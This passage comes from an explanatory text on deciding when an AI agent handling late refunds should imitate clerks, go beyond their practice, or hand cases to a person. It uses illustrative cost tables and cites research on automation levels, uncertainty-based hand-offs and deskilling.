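The shop can get a more useful number by checking results. It could apply its outcome measure to 100 late refunds in which the agent was at least 95% confident. If 20 turned out badly, the agent is right in only about 80% of such cases despite its confidence, and at \$40 a mistake it should have asked.

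### Six questions before comparing costs

An agent can imitate a clerk, extend what the clerks do, or hand off. Before comparing these options, the shop has to find out which are available. It can do this with the help of six questions, asked in the following order.

| Question | If the answer is no | At the returns desk |
|---|---|---|
| Do the demonstrators agree? | Find out why, and have a manager choose if their aims differ | Clerk A pays at once, and clerk B wants the kettle back first |
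| Is the practice current? | Replace the outdated step before imitating the rest | The \$50 limit ended on 1 March |
| Does the agent have the context the demonstrators had? | Supply it, or hand off to someone who has it | The supervisor answers by phone |
| Can the shop measure the outcome? | Don't extend, because nobody could tell whether the new method was better | Nobody knows how many refused customers were honest |
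| Can someone undo the action? | Add a limit, or have a person confirm it | The shop can recall a return label but not a payment to a fraudster |
| Does a person know more? | Don't hand off, because it adds delay without improving the decision | No clerk can tell whether the receipt in a blurred photograph is genuine |

The order matters because the later questions depend on the earlier answers. Until a manager has chosen between the aims of clerks A and B, nobody can tell which refunds are errors or calculate an error rate. If the limit has changed, the error rate from last year's cases is no longer valid. Buying better outcome data would also be a waste if the decision needs only the supervisor's reply.

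Sometimes the answers leave no good option. A customer may send an unreadable receipt for something expensive when the supervisor is away. The agent can then choose the action that is easiest to reverse, such as holding the money while the customer sends a clearer picture.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose the answers to the six questions allow all three options for late returns. The agent can imitate by doing what clerk A would do under the current rules, extend by paying the refund when the courier scans the parcel, or hand off by sending the case to a clerk. If it extends, it refunds an entire order by mistake in one case in a hundred, at a cost of \$500, because the courier's message contains the order number but not the item. The figures here are invented.

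| | Ordinary errors | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate | 10% | None |
| Extend | 5% | 1% chance of losing \$500 |
| Hand off | 5% | \$3 for the clerk's time |

If an ordinary error costs $L$, the expected costs are

$$\text{imitate: } 0.10L \qquad \text{extend: } 0.05L + 0.01 \times 500 \qquad \text{hand off: } 0.05L + 3$$

The best choice changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | Imitate | Extend | Hand off | Cheapest |
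|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary error costs \$40 | \$4 | \$7 | \$5 | Imitate |
| An ordinary error costs \$200 | \$20 | \$15 | \$13 | Hand off |
| \$40, and a check prevents the \$500 loss | \$4 | \$2 | \$5 | Extend |
| \$200, and the clerk is tired and errs 12% of the time | \$20 | \$15 | \$27 | Extend |
| \$200, and the queue adds \$3 of waiting | \$20 | \$15 | \$16 | Extend |

Extending halves the number of ordinary errors, but at \$40 it is still the most expensive option, because the rare loss costs more than the ordinary errors that extending prevents. A manager who looked only at error rates would choose extending. The check could be simple, such as having the payment program block any refund larger than the price of the returned item. It is worth adding if it costs less than \$2 a case.

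Without the check, the shop should imitate when an error costs less than \$60 and hand off when it costs more. Extending is never the best option in this comparison, because it makes as many ordinary errors as the clerk and its rare losses cost \$2 more per case than the clerk's time.

Extending beats imitating at \$40 only if the chance of the \$500 loss is below 0.4%. To show that with the usual 95% confidence, the shop would need about 750 cases without such a loss, so building the check is probably easier.

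The other rates need evidence too. Imitating stops being the cheapest option at \$40 once its error rate passes 12.5%. If the 10% figure comes from five errors in 50 reviewed cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 22%, so 50 cases aren't enough to choose between imitating and handing off. If the true rate is close to 12.5%, though, the options cost nearly the same, so a wrong choice loses little.

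These averages also hide differences between cases. A regular customer's kettle and a stranger's laptop are both late returns, but the agent should compare the costs separately for each where it can tell such cases apart.

### Choosing for each step

The best choice can change several times within one case. Take a late return with five steps: open the order, check the receipt, look up safety recalls, decide, and pay. The agent could read the order straight from the database, which no clerk does. It could imitate the clerks when it checks the receipt and looks up recalls. It could then send the supervisor one question with the facts attached and, once she replies, fill in the payment form as the clerks do.

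Handing off a single step usually costs less than handing off the whole case. If the supervisor can answer a prepared question in a third of the time, asking costs \$1 instead of \$3. If an error costs \$40, handing off then costs \$3 in total, which is less than imitating.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested handing off single steps, but to a larger language model rather than a person. A cheaper model acted by default and handed off the steps where it was most uncertain. The results below are for household tasks in a text-based simulation.

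| Who chose the actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Smaller model alone (Qwen3-80B) | 68% |
| Larger model alone (GPT-5.2) | 78% |
| Smaller model, with uncertain steps passed on | 81% |
| Smaller model, with random steps passed on | 77% |

Piatrashyn and colleagues found that passing about 15% of decisions to the larger model could match its performance. But passing on steps at random achieved most of the gain, so much of the benefit came simply from getting regular help. The gap between 77% and 81% is small, since each figure has a margin of one to three points.

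In a separate test, another model judged whether each of 2,411 agent steps was correct. When a correct step was compared with an incorrect one, a good measure of the agent's uncertainty about its action was higher for the incorrect step about 71% of the time, against 50% by chance. The same measure applied to the agent's written reasoning was higher for the incorrect step only 60% of the time. A confident explanation is therefore a weaker reason to let an agent proceed than confidence in the action.

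An error at one step should be judged by everything it leads to. Opening the wrong customer's order takes only a click to correct, but if the agent doesn't notice, it may pay the wrong person \$200. If the agent asks for approval only when it reaches the payment, the supervisor may approve the refund because it is reasonable for the order on the screen.

### Older ways to divide the work

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before language models. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. As the levels rise, the computer goes from suggesting an action, to acting if the person approves, to acting unless the person objects. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone.

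In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied such levels separately to four kinds of function: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the returns desk, a program could collect the order history and make the payment, while the supervisor still made the decision in between. This is close to the step-by-step division above.

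Their scheme describes how much a machine does, so it doesn't separate imitating from extending. The same level covers an agent that pays refunds as clerk A would and one that pays based on the courier's scan. The shop needs to know which it has, because only the second can go wrong in ways no clerk ever did. Critics also object to treating automation as a single scale on which the machine can do more only if the person does less. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

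The scheme deals better than the three-way comparison with the people who still have a role in the work. Its main tests are their mental workload, their awareness of what is going on, whether they become complacent, and whether they lose skill. Its secondary tests are the machine's reliability and the consequences of its actions. The three-way comparison accounts for errors and time but not for these effects on people, so a division of work can come out best even if it leaves a supervisor approving prepared questions without reading them.

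Neither approach involves asking workers which tasks they would like to keep. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on this question. The workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks they rated, even after considering job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. They often wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

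Such answers matter to a company that depends on its staff to demonstrate the work. Clerks might gladly record how they copy order numbers between programs but be much less willing to record how they calm an angry customer. Recording both without asking can lead to a dispute, as it did at Meta. However, the answers can't show whether an agent would do a task well, and workers may change their minds after using one.

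### Handed-off cases become training data

Once an agent takes over part of a job, new recordings of the clerks no longer represent the whole job. Suppose the shop gets 100 late returns a month, and the agent hands the 20 hardest to the clerks, who refuse 12 of them. The clerks would have refused 8 of the other 80, so their refusal rate across all 100 would be 20%, but in the new recordings it is 60%. If the shop retrains the agent on the new recordings alone, and the agent can't tell hard cases from ordinary ones, it will start refusing most late returns.

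If the shop added the agent's 80 decisions to the training data, the agent would learn from its own mistakes as if a clerk had made them on purpose. If the shop labels every record with who made the decision, it can at least leave the agent's decisions out.

A better remedy is to hand off a few ordinary cases at random. If the agent sends 5% of the 80 to a clerk, it collects four a month, and each should count 20 times in training because it stands for 20 cases. In general, a case that the agent hands off with probability $p$ gets the weight

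$$w = \frac{1}{p}$$

Kiyani and colleagues use the same correction to adjust their threshold. Four cases a month are too few to learn much from, but a year's worth would give the shop a fair idea of what its clerks do with ordinary late returns.

The clerk should decide these cases without seeing the agent's answer, since people tend to go along with a recommendation. If an error costs \$40, each random hand-off costs \$1 more than imitating, or \$4 a month. The four cases also help the shop check how accurate the agent is when it would have acted alone. Mou and colleagues also suggest occasional extra hand-offs, because an agent that rarely asks can't notice when a tired person has recovered.

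### People lose practice

Before the agent was deployed, three clerks each handled about 33 late returns a month. Now they each handle 8, because they share only 20 hard cases and 4 random ones. With less practice, they may well get worse at handling late returns, but the rule for handing off cases is based on the assumption that they won't.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a loss among experienced doctors. Four Polish centres had introduced a program that highlights possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the program, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.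 Spotting growths on a screen is also a different skill from judging a late return.

Even a small loss of skill among the clerks could change the shop's best choice. Their error rate starts at 5%. When an error costs \$200, handing off beats extending only while that rate is below 6%, and beats imitating only while it is below 8.5%. The agent could then take over more cases, leaving the clerks with even less practice. The shop would also have fewer people worth recording the next time a rule changes, and fewer who would notice that the agent's habits had become outdated.

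The clerks' error rate will rise even if their skill hasn't changed, because the agent now sends them mostly hard cases. To check whether they are losing skill, the shop can give them similar written test cases of equal difficulty every few months. If their scores fall, the agent can send them more ordinary returns until they improve, which costs an extra dollar per return.
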